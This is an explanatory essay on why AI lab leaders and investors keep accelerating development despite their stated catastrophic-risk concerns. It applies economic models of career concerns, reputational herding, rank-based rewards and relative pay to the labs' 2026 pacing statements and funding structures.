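# Why decision makers at AI labs and their funders act against their own risk judgments

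## What AI leaders say, what they do and who decides

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The leading American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI business of SpaceX, formerly xAI. Several of their leaders have said for years that the technology could do catastrophic damage, yet they have kept building it quickly, with money from investors who have heard the same warnings. Economists know of a similar puzzle in other fields, particularly fund management, where decision makers sometimes take risks that they privately think are too large.

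In September 2026 the heads of four rival AI labs supported "pacing", by which they meant deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, without stopping development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied within hours: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay the same day, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

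The companies went on competing. By 19 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models, which Mowshowitz (2026) listed in a single week's newsletter, *AI #195*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's data run from mid-August to late October, before and after Amodei's essay, so they show how fast Anthropic was moving around the time its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, but not whether anyone eased off afterwards. The labs could in theory slow their models' progress at any time, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out.

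### Who decides and who pays

Inside a lab, the chief executive and a few senior colleagues choose what to train, how much computing power to buy and when to release a model. They answer to a board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders usually elect the directors, but at Anthropic a trust elects four of the seven and the founders control the vote for the other three (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its leaders also answer to Alphabet's executives.

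Employees can voice concerns but have little say in decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Amodei also signed. Researchers do not set release dates, though they can sign statements, complain or resign, and a lab that loses enough of them is in trouble.

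AI labs have several kinds of funder, and large technology companies are among the biggest. After Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to Zinner's reading of the prospectus, in shares that carry no general vote. Google also owns another frontier lab outright. Seven companies, including Google, bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one, and five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom, for example, supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to lend it money towards the rent, and has bought about $1 billion of its stock. An investor in that position profits from Anthropic's growth as both a shareholder and a supplier, and would lose in both roles if growth slowed.

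Zinner found no evidence that a supplier has used its contracts to pressure Anthropic, but the contracts may put pressure on the company anyway. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026. A company with bills that large can't easily let its revenue fall, whatever its chief executive thinks of the risk.

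Venture capital funds and sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of states, put money into labs while the companies are still private. Once a lab lists on a stock exchange, anyone can buy shares in it. Many of the new owners will be savers who never chose the shares themselves, because their pension or mutual fund bought them. A pension trustee, a fund manager, a board and a chief executive may all stand between a schoolteacher's pension contribution and a decision to train a larger model, each deciding with other people's money or on other people's behalf.

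Every link in that chain can have an agency problem, a conflict that arises when someone decides on behalf of others and gains or loses differently from them. For example, an estate agent may urge a seller to take the first decent offer. Another $10,000 would matter a good deal to the seller, but the agent's share would hardly cover the work of another weekend of viewings.

For funders, "risk" can mean financial loss or danger from the technology, and the two are easily confused. A fund manager may think a lab's shares are overpriced and expect to lose money on them. She may also, or instead, think the technology is dangerous to everyone. Buying the shares despite the first worry risks her clients' savings, while buying them despite the second helps fund a danger that falls mostly on other people. Research on fund managers deals almost entirely with financial risk, so applying its findings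 to catastrophic risk requires a further argument.

### Three meanings of acting against one's own judgment

Suppose the head of a lab says in public that AI is advancing too fast and then approves the next, larger training run. She may be willing to slow her lab even if no rival followed, and be deterred only by the prospect of losing her job, her fortune or her standing in the field. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a similar explanation in a February 2026 interview that NDTV carried. He said he believed that every chief executive of a main AI company wants to "disarm" but cannot do so unilaterally, because investors would fire them. He added that some had told him so in private. This evidence is second-hand, and "unilaterally" is ambiguous. A chief executive who says she can't stop alone may mean that she would lose her job, or that stopping alone would do no good.

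Or she may mean that she would slow down only if her rivals did, which is mostly what the labs say. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects on society, wrote that it expected Anthropic to slow or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Felstead quotes the passage in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), along with the institute's reason for not going first, which is that a lone pause would change who is in front without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks. Similarly, Amodei's September plan commits Anthropic alone to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, but makes limits on the rate of progress wait for agreement among companies in democratic countries, and then among governments. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals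 Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likens the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side will hold back without some assurance that the other will not exploit it.

A leader may also not believe the doubts she states. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said of the labs' warnings that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the regulation Amodei wants would entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors. Amodei had answered this sort of charge months before: "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest" (Angelo, 2026). These statements don't settle whether warnings serve a lab's commercial interest. Frightening talk can put off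 customers and invite regulators, but it can also advertise how powerful a product is.

Suppose a chief executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if every lab races and 5 percent if they all slow. Whether she should slow alone depends on the chance if her lab slows and the others do not. If she puts that at 9 percent, then ignoring the benefits lost to delay, she has a reason to slow alone, and if she races anyway, she probably has a personal motive. If she puts it at 11 percent, because a less careful rival would take the lead, then by her own judgment she should race, even though she thinks the situation is bad, and rewriting her contract would not change that. Felstead notes that a lab might easily arrive at the higher figure, since each may believe itself more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. If she privately thinks the chance is one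 in a million whatever anybody does, then she does not believe the higher figures she gives in public.

### What evidence would tell them apart

The three meanings predict different conduct once the leader's circumstances change.

| The leader... | If rivals keep racing, but slowing would cost her nothing personally | If rivals slow too, and outsiders can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| would slow alone but for the personal cost | slows | slows |
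| would slow only if rivals did | keeps going | slows |
| does not hold the doubt she states | keeps going | keeps going, or looks for a way out |

The right-hand column shows why even a sincere promise to slow together reveals less about a leader's reasons than it seems to. If every lab slows, none falls behind, so a leader who fears for her job can slow without risking it. Anthropic's conditional offer is what one would expect from either a leader who thinks slowing alone is useless or one who thinks it is right but is afraid to do it.

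Nobody can run an experiment that varies what leaders personally stand to lose while holding their rivals' behaviour fixed, but differences between companies can approximate one. Some founders are very hard for investors to remove, while a hired manager may have no such protection. If those founders develop AI just as fast as managers who are easy to dismiss, fear of dismissal explains little. Concern for wealth and reputation could still matter, since a founder whose job is safe can still see her shares fall and her best researchers leave.

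People who resign also have less to lose personally by speaking out. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", in a post that Curi and colleagues quote. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly supported him without leaving, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Such statements make it hard to argue that the fear inside the labs is all marketing. They are much weaker evidence of what chief executives believe, because Coxon and Hubinger are researchers and the people who resign over a risk are likely to be those who rate it highest.

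A leader's actions best show whether her doubt is real when the public is not the audience, or when acting on the doubt means giving something up. Internal messages, testimony under oath and instructions to lobbyists are all better evidence than an essay, and so is forgoing money. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This is some evidence that he is sincere, though a company may have other reasons to delay a share sale.

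David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, Berkowitz reports. If they did not, Sacks said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage. But declining the dare would not prove this, because a leader who sincerely believes that slowing alone is useless would also decline.

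If AI leaders failed to slow down together, that would not prove they were insincere, because the law may forbid a joint slowdown. American antitrust law treats an agreement among competitors to limit output as one of the most serious offences, and Felstead argues that a court might treat a joint pause as such an agreement and condemn it without hearing the safety case. Altman has weakened this excuse somewhat by saying that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addresses AI safety, though addressing safety is a smaller promise than slowing down.

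Of the three meanings, only the one about what a leader would personally lose describes an agency problem in the strict sense. A leader who waits for her rivals might do the same if she owned the whole company and answered to nobody. If she states doubts she doesn't have, she is misleading the public but still acting on her own beliefs.

A leader who speeds up development to keep her job is still serving her shareholders faithfully if they want speed. The harm then falls on outsiders or on savers whose money others invest. Anthropic's case is less simple because it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that binds it to more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares, states that it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A chief executive there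 who raced only to protect her position could be failing people she has a duty to consider, even if every shareholder were pleased.

### Four explanations

Some further terms come from the study of managers and their employers. People have career concerns when their decisions today are affected by wanting to look able to current and future employers or clients. For example, a new teacher might drill her class for an exam because the head will see the results, though she thinks the pupils would learn more from projects. Relative performance evaluation means judging or paying people by how their results compare with their peers'. A lecturer does this by giving the top tenth of the class an A, however well or badly everyone wrote.

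In finance, the standard of comparison is the benchmark, an index or peer group against which clients judge a fund. A saver whose fund gained 8 percent in a year when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 10 percent may feel that the manager lost her money. (AI researchers use the same word for the tests they set their models; "model tests" is a clearer name for those.)

Herding means copying others instead of acting on one's own information. Reputational herding happens because being wrong alone damages a reputation more than being wrong along with others. For example, someone organising an office dinner has heard of a better restaurant but books the chain that every other department uses, because nobody will blame her if the food there is bad.

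Four explanations of the labs' conduct draw on these ideas or reject them.

- Leaders and investors follow their rivals to protect their reputations and jobs, since falling behind alone looks like incompetence and a disaster that everyone shares does not.
- Rewards depend so heavily on rank, with first place worth far more than second, that they push leaders into gambles they would otherwise refuse.
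- Competition alone would make anyone race, with or without a boss or a career to protect, because all would prefer that everyone slow down and none gains by slowing alone.
- Leaders are following their own judgment after all, either because they think it better that they build the technology than that someone else does, or because they have come to believe what it is profitable to believe.

The reputation explanation requires that leaders would slow down if doing so didn't hurt them personally, and the competition explanation requires that they are waiting for their rivals to slow down. Rewards for rank fit the first explanation if they go to the leader personally and the second if they go to the company. The last explanation covers leaders whose warnings are insincere, but also those who sincerely warn of the risks and still think going ahead is their best option. Leaders in the second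 group are not acting against their own judgment.

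## The view that leaders follow rivals to protect their reputations and jobs

The most direct testimony for the reputation explanation comes from Stuart Russell, who told the news agency AFP at an AI summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026 that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm". In Courthouse News' version, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Russell says that some chief executives have also said this in public, and notes that Altman has said on the record that AI could lead to human extinction.

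Russell has studied AI for more than 40 years and wrote one of its standard textbooks, so lab chiefs plausibly confide in him. But nobody else can check what they told him in private, or how many of them did. He said "I believe" before making the claim about all of them, so part of it is his own inference. Altman's statement supports only half of the claim, since someone can think AI might kill everyone without wanting to stop building it. "My investors would fire me" is also a comfortable thing for a lab chief to tell a critic.

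The part about investors is also AFP's paraphrase. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), Fortune's article on the same interview, gives two reasons, dismissal and the prospect that competitors would take the company's place. The second belongs to the competition explanation.

Even if Russell is right about the investors, they need not be reckless to fire a cautious chief executive. They can't observe her judgment directly, so they compare her results with her rivals'. *Rational herding in financial economics* (Devenow and Welch, 1996) cites evidence that top managers tend to lose their jobs when their firm does badly relative to its industry, but not when the whole industry does badly. It also quotes John Maynard Keynes, who wrote that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Economists have since worked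 out the conditions under which Keynes's claim is true.

### How a career changes decisions

Holmström (1999) showed in *Managerial Incentive Problems* that a manager's performance today can affect her future wages even if no contract links them. In his model, a manager's output each year is the sum of her ability, her effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and neither they nor she knows how able she is. Employers pay her what they expect her to produce, so a good year raises her next wage by raising their estimate of her ability.

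She therefore works hard to look talented. Employers expect this and allow for it, so her effort doesn't mislead them. But she can't stop, because they would mistake the drop in output for a lack of talent.

The pressure on a manager to prove herself fades as her record grows. If employers initially know as much about her as they would learn from one year's output, the first year's result makes up half of their new estimate, and the tenth year's an eleventh. But if her ability changes over time, old results become less informative and she has to keep proving herself. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) later corrected some mathematical errors, which left the results qualitatively the same.

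Career concerns also affect which risks a manager takes. Suppose half of all managers are able, and that able managers' projects succeed 80 percent of the time and weak managers' projects 50 percent. A success then raises the chance that a manager is able from 50 percent to 62 percent, and a failure cuts it to 29 percent. Since 65 percent of projects succeed, the average across outcomes is still 50 percent, so investing puts her reputation at risk without improving it on average. If she dislikes risk, she would rather say that she found nothing worth investing in. If she does invest, she prefers projects whose failure people would blame on outside causes.

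By itself, the desire to protect their reputations and jobs would make AI lab leaders cautious, because people will judge whoever orders a giant training run by its result. This motive can explain racing only if slowing down would draw more attention, which depends on what everyone else is doing.

### Why a manager copies her peer

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, studied managers who copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. In their model, two managers, here called Ana and Beth, each get a private signal, good or bad, about whether an investment will be profitable. Ana goes first and publicly invests or declines. Beth sees Ana's choice and makes the same one, whatever her own signal. Once the outcome is known, employers judge each manager's ability by whether she was right and whether the two made the same choice. Neither manager knows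 her own ability, and both care only about what employers conclude, not about profit.

The model assumes that able managers tend to see the same signal, because they are detecting something real, while weak managers see only noise. Agreement is therefore a sign of ability even if both managers turn out to be wrong, since two able people can draw the same wrong conclusion from misleading evidence, for instance when a market looks healthy just before it crashes.

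For example, suppose half of managers are able. All the able ones see the same signal, which is right 80 percent of the time, and each weak one sees the result of her own coin toss. If employers assume that everyone follows her own signal, they will put the chance that Beth is able at these levels:

| Beth was... | along with Ana | alone |
|---|---|---|
| right | 65% | 53% |
| wrong | 46% | 13% |

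The 13 percent comes from counting pairs of managers. If Beth is able and is wrong alone, Ana must be weak, since two able managers would have agreed. Beth is able and Ana is weak in a quarter of all pairs. Beth's signal is wrong in a fifth of those, and Ana's coin toss is right in half of the cases where Beth is wrong, which leaves 2.5 percent of all pairs. Beth is wrong alone in 18.75 percent of all pairs, so when she is wrong alone, the chance that she is able is 2.5 divided by 18.75, or about 13 percent.

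Now suppose Ana has invested and Beth's signal is bad. The two signals cancel out, so Beth thinks the investment is as likely to fail as to succeed. If she copies Ana, they will be right or wrong together, and Beth's reputation will average 55.5 percent. If she declines, she will be right or wrong alone, and it will average 33 percent. Beth therefore copies Ana, even though being right alone (53 percent) would be better for her reputation than being wrong together (46 percent).

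Employers were therefore wrong to assume that Beth would follow her own signal. Economists would say that doing so is not an equilibrium, which is a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from, given what everyone expects. Employers who understand this learn nothing from Beth's agreement and leave their estimate of her at 50 percent, so copying doesn't raise her reputation. She still copies, because their estimate would fall to 33 percent if she openly disagreed and they concluded that she had seen the opposite signal.

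This can cost the people whose money she invests. Suppose success earns $100 million and failure loses $150 million. Ana's good signal makes success 65 percent likely, so she has an expected gain of $12.5 million and is right to invest. Beth knows of a good signal and a bad one, which put the chance of success back at 50 percent. She has an expected loss of $25 million but invests anyway. Like Beth, Russell's lab chiefs would privately think the investment was bad but make it because declining alone would look worse.

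People also copy one another because they treat others' decisions as evidence, a process Devenow and Welch call a "cascade". An investor with bad news about a company sees three others buy its shares, reasonably concludes that they know something, and buys too. Similarly, a lab head might reason that the other labs would have stopped if the danger were so great. She would then have changed her mind about the danger, so she would not be acting against her own judgment, and making her job more secure would not restore her earlier view.

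### Who follows and who stands apart

Concern for reputation can make managers copy each other even without shared blame. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a 2000 comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper of the same title, that this can happen even if able managers' signals are no more alike than their accuracy implies. Scharfstein and Stein thought the signals had to be more alike because they had assumed a special case. In the example above, that case is an investment that starts with exactly even odds.

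Suppose instead that everyone starts out thinking the investment is 60 percent likely to succeed, and that the managers' errors are independent. Employers then have no reason to care whether Beth agreed with Ana. They put the chance that Beth is able at 62 percent if she was right and 29 percent if she was wrong. Ana gets a good signal and invests. Beth gets a bad signal, which cancels Ana's good one, so she again thinks the investment is 60 percent likely to succeed. On average, employers will put the chance that she is able at 48 percent if she invests and 42 percent if she declines, so she invests.

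Beth does this because the investment will probably succeed, and employers reward her for being right regardless of how much money is at stake. This matters for AI, where the feared outcome may be unlikely but enormous. A chief executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent thinks the optimists have a 90 percent chance of being right. If people will judge her by whether her prediction came true, siding with the optimists is safer for her reputation, even if she thinks a 10 percent risk is far too high to take.

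But people who know how able they are tend not to copy others. In the example with the table, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula implies that Beth stops copying if her private evidence puts the chance that she is able above two thirds. Confident managers say what they think. Some less confident ones contradict their predecessors to look confident too, which is also wasteful.

A manager may also avoid an unusual choice because it makes her harder to judge. Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, considered managers who can use their industry's standard method or a better one, meaning one at least as likely to reach any given level of results. Most managers may still refuse the better method. Employers can judge a manager who uses the standard method fairly accurately by comparing her with others who faced the same conditions. An innovator's results also depend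 on the quirks of her method, so they are a less accurate guide to her ability. An average manager would keep her job if employers judged her accurately, so she doesn't want to risk a run of bad luck making her look incompetent. Very weak managers have less to lose from being judged less accurately, and very strong ones are unlikely to lose their jobs over it, so both are more likely to innovate.

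A lab head who slows down alone is harder to judge. If her next model does worse than a rival's, investors can't easily tell whether she was careful or her team was weak. By Zwiebel's reasoning, the leaders most likely to slow down alone are those with outstanding reputations and those who are losing anyway.

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, make almost the opposite prediction about managers who are starting a project. Able managers have better information and so have reason to act on it more boldly. A manager who wants to look like a fast learner therefore exaggerates what she knows and departs further from the expected course than her evidence warrants. Later the same motive makes her stubborn, since changing course would suggest that her early information was poor.

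On this account, a founder who staked her reputation on building ever larger models might find it hard to slow down even if she had no rivals. Yet founders could also stand out by giving the loudest warning. Changing one's mind doesn't always look bad either, and it can even be a sign of ability if able people are the ones whose information improves fastest.

### From fund managers to lab leaders

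There are thousands of fund managers but only a handful of frontier labs, which could make lab leaders either more or less likely to copy rivals to protect their reputations. Investors can easily compare a few labs, and the labs' leaders presumably see much of the same evidence, since they read the same research and hire one another's staff. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which models such copying among company decision makers, predicts more of it when experts' information is highly correlated. But doing what everyone else did is a weaker excuse when there are only a few others. A single lab that slowed down might also change what the others did, so its leader has to think about strategy as well as reputation.

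Most of the best-known lab leaders are founders with long records, which weakens the argument. Holmström's reasoning implies that one more result should barely change what people think of them. They may also be confident enough in their own ability to avoid copying rivals. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that people with high reputations copy less, partly because their standing protects them if things go badly. None of this settles whether investors could remove them.

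But AI changes so quickly that old successes may be poor evidence of who can build the next model. This resembles Holmström's case of changing ability, where the pressure never goes away. Founders also need to impress people other than an employer. Anthropic can't pay for the computing it has ordered unless it keeps persuading customers and investors that it can compete, and every lab must persuade researchers to stay.

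The models also require that peers and evaluators can see what each manager does. AI model releases meet this condition well, since anyone can compare a new model with its rivals within days. Outsiders find it much harder to see how long a lab spent on safety work or what it decided not to train. If reputation drives leaders, we would expect those with private doubts to keep pace with rivals in what outsiders can see and to be more cautious in what they can't. A leader who believed that speed was right would have no reason to treat the two differently.

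Leaders may also voice their doubts together. Devenow and Welch describe a model by Raghuram Rajan in which weak bankers hide their bad loans until enough other banks have admitted to theirs that they can do the same without standing out. New England's banks behaved much like this, holding back for many quarters until one of them admitted its bad loans. In September 2026, the lab heads all voiced support for pacing within a day. This could be similar, since the others risked little by agreeing once Amodei had said it. They might equally have agreed because they thought Amodei was right, or because refusing would have looked bad.

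Copying can explain why a lab keeps up with its rivals, but not why it would try to pull ahead. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, Ana moves first and follows her own signal. A fear of standing out could explain the acceleration METR found at Anthropic only if rivals had sped up too.

### When nobody is left to assign blame

Following rivals gives a leader less protection from blame if people survive an AI accident and can trace it to one company's model. When a market crashes, most funds lose money together, and a manager can fairly say that nobody saw it coming. After an AI accident of this kind, the leader of the company responsible could not count on sharing the blame, even though its rivals had been racing too. That gives leaders a selfish reason to prevent such accidents.

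The table roughly shows the incentives for disasters that the whole industry causes. Suppose Ana is racing, and her rival Beth must choose between racing too and slowing down alone. If all goes well, Beth's reputation is 65 percent if she raced and 13 percent if she slowed. If disaster strikes and people survive to judge her, it is 46 percent if she raced and 53 percent if she slowed. Slowing therefore raises her reputation by 7 points if there is a disaster and lowers it by 52 if there isn't. If she cares only about her reputation, she should slow only if she thinks disaster is at least 88 percent likely.

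If the disaster would kill everyone, those 7 points disappear, because nobody would be left to admit that she was right. There would also be no blame to share. Her reputation would matter only if humanity survived, and then she would look foolish for having slowed down. Unless she is certain of extinction, concern for her reputation will always favour racing. This strengthens the argument in principle, but it makes little difference to a leader who puts the risk at 10 percent, since her reputation would favour racing even if the disaster left survivors.

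Extinction also weakens the argument, probably by much more, because the decision maker would die too. A fund manager survives losing her clients' savings, and the managers in these models care only about their reputations. A lab head would lose her life, and so would any children she has. If slowing down while rivals continued would cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9, it would also cut her own chance of dying that way by one percentage point. Many people would give up a job for that, particularly if they were already rich.

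A leader's fear of dying restrains her much less if she thinks that slowing down without her rivals would hardly help. Suppose it would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. She might well not give up her career for such a small gain in her own safety, but across eight billion people it would save 80,000 lives on average. She could race without expecting to share the blame with anyone, because she counts only her own life.

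## The view that rewards for rank push leaders to take risks

If money and admiration went mainly to whoever was in front, a leader would have a reason to overtake her rivals and not just keep up with them. The greater the rewards for first place compared with second, the more she might risk to reach it.

### Why employers compare managers with their peers

A company's results depend partly on luck that its whole industry shares, so employers have a good reason to judge managers against their peers. Covid hurt every airline, for example, and a board that looked only at profit might have blamed its chief executive for the pandemic's effects. Comparing her airline with others removes the shared luck. The comparison can also make a good result look worse, as when a company grows by 7 percent but its peers grow by 15 percent. Strategic Finance's *The Effect of Relative Performance Evaluations*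 gives both examples.

A simple contract of this kind has the formula:

pay = a + b × (own result − c × peer's result)

Here a is a fixed salary, b is what the manager earns for each point of performance, and c is the weight on her peer's result. Suppose a is $1 million and b is $100,000 per percentage point of growth. If c is 0, a manager whose company grows by 7 percent earns $1.7 million, however her peer does. If c is 1 and the peer's company grows by 15 percent, she earns $200,000. If a recession takes 5 points off both companies' growth, her pay falls by $500,000 when c is 0 but doesn't change when c is 1.

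Under the same formula, she can earn more by hurting the peer. Suppose a price war would reduce her company's growth by 1 point and the peer's by 3. Starting it loses her $100,000 if c is 0 but gains her $200,000 if c is 1, because the gap between the companies moves 2 points in her favour. If the peer's chief executive has the same contract and retaliates, both companies lose 4 points of growth, and both executives earn what they would have earned without the war. Their shareholders bear the whole loss, though their customers pay lower prices.

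Removing shared luck from a manager's reward also removes shared disasters. That is fair if managers can't affect them, as no airline boss could have prevented Covid, but AI leaders may be able to affect theirs. Suppose racing would gain a lab 3 points but add a 10 percent chance of an accident that loses every lab 60 points, perhaps because governments then restrict the whole industry. On average the lab loses 3 points and its peer loses 6. The lab's leader won't race if c is 0, but she will if c is above one half, because her peer's losses then raise her reward by more than her own lab's losses lower it. The models of reputation in the previous section also protected managers who failed together, but only because employers were unsure who was able, whereas here the protection comes from the formula itself.

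### Prizes for coming first

In a tournament, pay depends on rank alone, so a narrow win earns as much as a huge one. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed employers who pay this way. The incentive to work comes from the gap between the prizes. If an extra hour a day raises a worker's chance of a promotion by 1 percentage point, and the promotion is worth $500,000, the extra hour is worth $5,000 to her, and doubling the prize doubles that. Lazear and Rosen showed that pay by rank can produce the same efficient effort as pay by output if workers don't mind risk.

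But contestants may also choose how much risk to take, and then their choice can depend on who is ahead. Suppose a $100 million contract will go to the lab whose model scores highest on a test. One lab is 10 points behind a rival whose score is final, and has time for one more training run. Its standard method would add 5 points. An experimental method has a 30 percent chance of adding 12 points and a 70 percent chance of damaging the model and lowering its score by 20 points.

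| | Chance of winning with the standard method | Chance of winning with the experimental method |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 10 points behind | 0% | 30% |
| Lab 10 points ahead | 100% | 30% |

The experimental method loses about 10 points on average, so a lab that earned money for each point would never use it. The lab that is behind should use it anyway, because losing by 30 points is no worse than losing by 5. A lab that was 10 points ahead of a rival that had finished should refuse the same gamble. If the deadline left time for three more runs, the lab that is behind could add 15 points by the standard method and win without gambling.

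A race with no deadline can have a similar effect. Cabral's *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (2003) gives conditions under which the leader of such a race picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, patient competitors behave this way once one of them is far enough ahead.

A leader that avoids gambles can still move quickly. In the two-company model of *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower is more likely to choose the riskier path, but the leader invests more. A lab in front might therefore speed up while becoming more careful about which methods it tries. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic could fit this pattern, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's methods became riskier or safer.

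Reputational herding makes people act alike, whereas a tournament gives those who are behind a reason to differ, since a lab that copies the leading lab will probably stay second. But seeing a losing lab try something unusual would not show which explanation was right, because Zwiebel's model of reputation predicts the same behavior. The leading lab is a better test, because Zwiebel's reasoning implies that a strong reputation frees the head of that lab to do something unusual, while in a tournament she should protect her lead.

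All these gambles put the contestant's own results at risk. Skipping safety tests is different because it reliably saves time and carries a small chance of harm, mostly to other people. It should tempt any lab that could gain or keep a place by saving that time. A lab two weeks behind could overtake its rival by skipping a month of tests, and a lab two weeks ahead might skip them to stay in front. A lab a year ahead, or hopelessly behind, would gain little. If so, a close race is more dangerous than one in which a lab is far behind and desperate.

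### Why investors may buy what they think is overpriced

Judging investors by comparison can also lead them to follow the crowd. In *Herding and delegated portfolio management*, Naik and Maug (2011) worked out that the best contracts for fund managers always include some comparison with a benchmark. This leads managers to choose a mix of investments closer to the benchmark's, sometimes against their better information.

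Suppose AI companies make up 10 percent of an index, and a fund manager thinks their shares are too expensive. If she owns none and they rise by 50 percent while other shares stay flat, she falls 5 points behind the index. If they halve, she finishes 5 points ahead. She can avoid this risk to her pay by putting 10 percent of the fund into them, but her clients then lose 5 percent of their savings if the shares halve. Her employers may want her to do this, since Naik and Maug found that the trustees who hire managers often prefer them to follow the benchmark.

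Palomino, in *Relative Performance Equilibrium in Financial Markets*, found instead that managers who try to beat one another choose riskier investments than they would if they cared only about their own returns. A manager can be sure of matching an index by copying it, but has to invest differently from rivals to finish ahead of them. One fund manager might buy AI shares she distrusts to avoid falling behind an index, and another might buy far more of them in the hope of finishing first. Studies of mutual funds have looked for both effects.

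People who invest their own money may also care how they compare with others. *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2007) models rational investors who dislike risk but still put too much money into a risky new technology, sometimes so much that they should expect to lose money. They do so because they will later compete with one another for things in limited supply, such as houses.

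Suppose shares in a new technology have a one in eight chance of paying back seven times their price, and otherwise become worthless. A $100,000 investment then returns $87,500 on average, so it is a bad bet. But everyone else in town has $200,000 and has put half of it into the shares. If the technology succeeds, each neighbour will have $800,000, and someone who kept her $200,000 in the bank won't be able to afford a house there. If it fails, she will be richer than her neighbours, but that may matter much less to her than being priced out. Buying the shares insures her against her neighbours getting rich, so she might buy them even if she knows they are overpriced. If enough people reason like this, the price stays high.

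DeMarzo told Rigoglioso (2007), who described the research for Stanford's business school, that "investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich." Companies can overinvest too. In the late 1990s, telecommunications firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and by 2003 the networks had lost more than 90 percent of their peak value. The theory fits this episode, but so does the simpler explanation that the firms overestimated demand.

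Experiments give the general idea some support. Haruvy, in *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets*, found that bubbles in laboratory markets grew larger when traders learned what the highest earner had made than when they compared themselves with people who had done worse. Haruvy suggests that traders who see someone doing better may feel that they are losing, and that people often take more risks to escape a loss. The traders were not competing for houses, so the experiment is better evidence that comparison encourages bubbles than that DeMarzo and his colleagues correctly explained why.

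### What happens in ordinary companies

Shareholders might want to avoid relative pay if it encourages costly fights. Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, argued that this is why executives' pay so seldom fell when rivals did well. In their model, shareholders gain when firms compete less aggressively, so the best contract rewards an executive for her rivals' success as well as her own, which makes c negative. If c were −0.5 in the earlier example, starting the price war would cost the chief executive $250,000.

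Aggarwal and Samwick compared executives' pay with their rivals' results across American industries. Pay rose when rivals did well, and rose more strongly in more competitive industries, as their model predicted. This could mean that boards wanted to soften competition, or that they had failed to adjust pay for luck shared by the whole industry.

Since then, contracts that explicitly tie executives' pay to how they perform against their peers have become common. Strategic Finance reports that the share of companies using them for top managers rose from about 20 percent in 2006 to 65 percent more recently. The average chief executive with such a contract can earn up to about $7 million by beating her peers.

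Feichter, Moers and Timmermans (2022), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Competitive Aggressiveness*, studied how these contracts affect competition among large American companies. They looked for pairs of companies that named each other as peers, because then one executive's gain is the other's loss. They measured aggression by counting price cuts, new products, lawsuits and other competitive moves reported in news headlines. Their data covered 2006 to 2017, and companies averaged about 33 such moves a year.

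Among companies that used relative pay, those with the most mutual peers made about 36 percent more moves than those with none, and their moves were more varied. They also tended to spend more on advertising and earn lower profit margins. The link was stronger when the executives worked in the same industry, had similar amounts at stake and were judged on the same measures.

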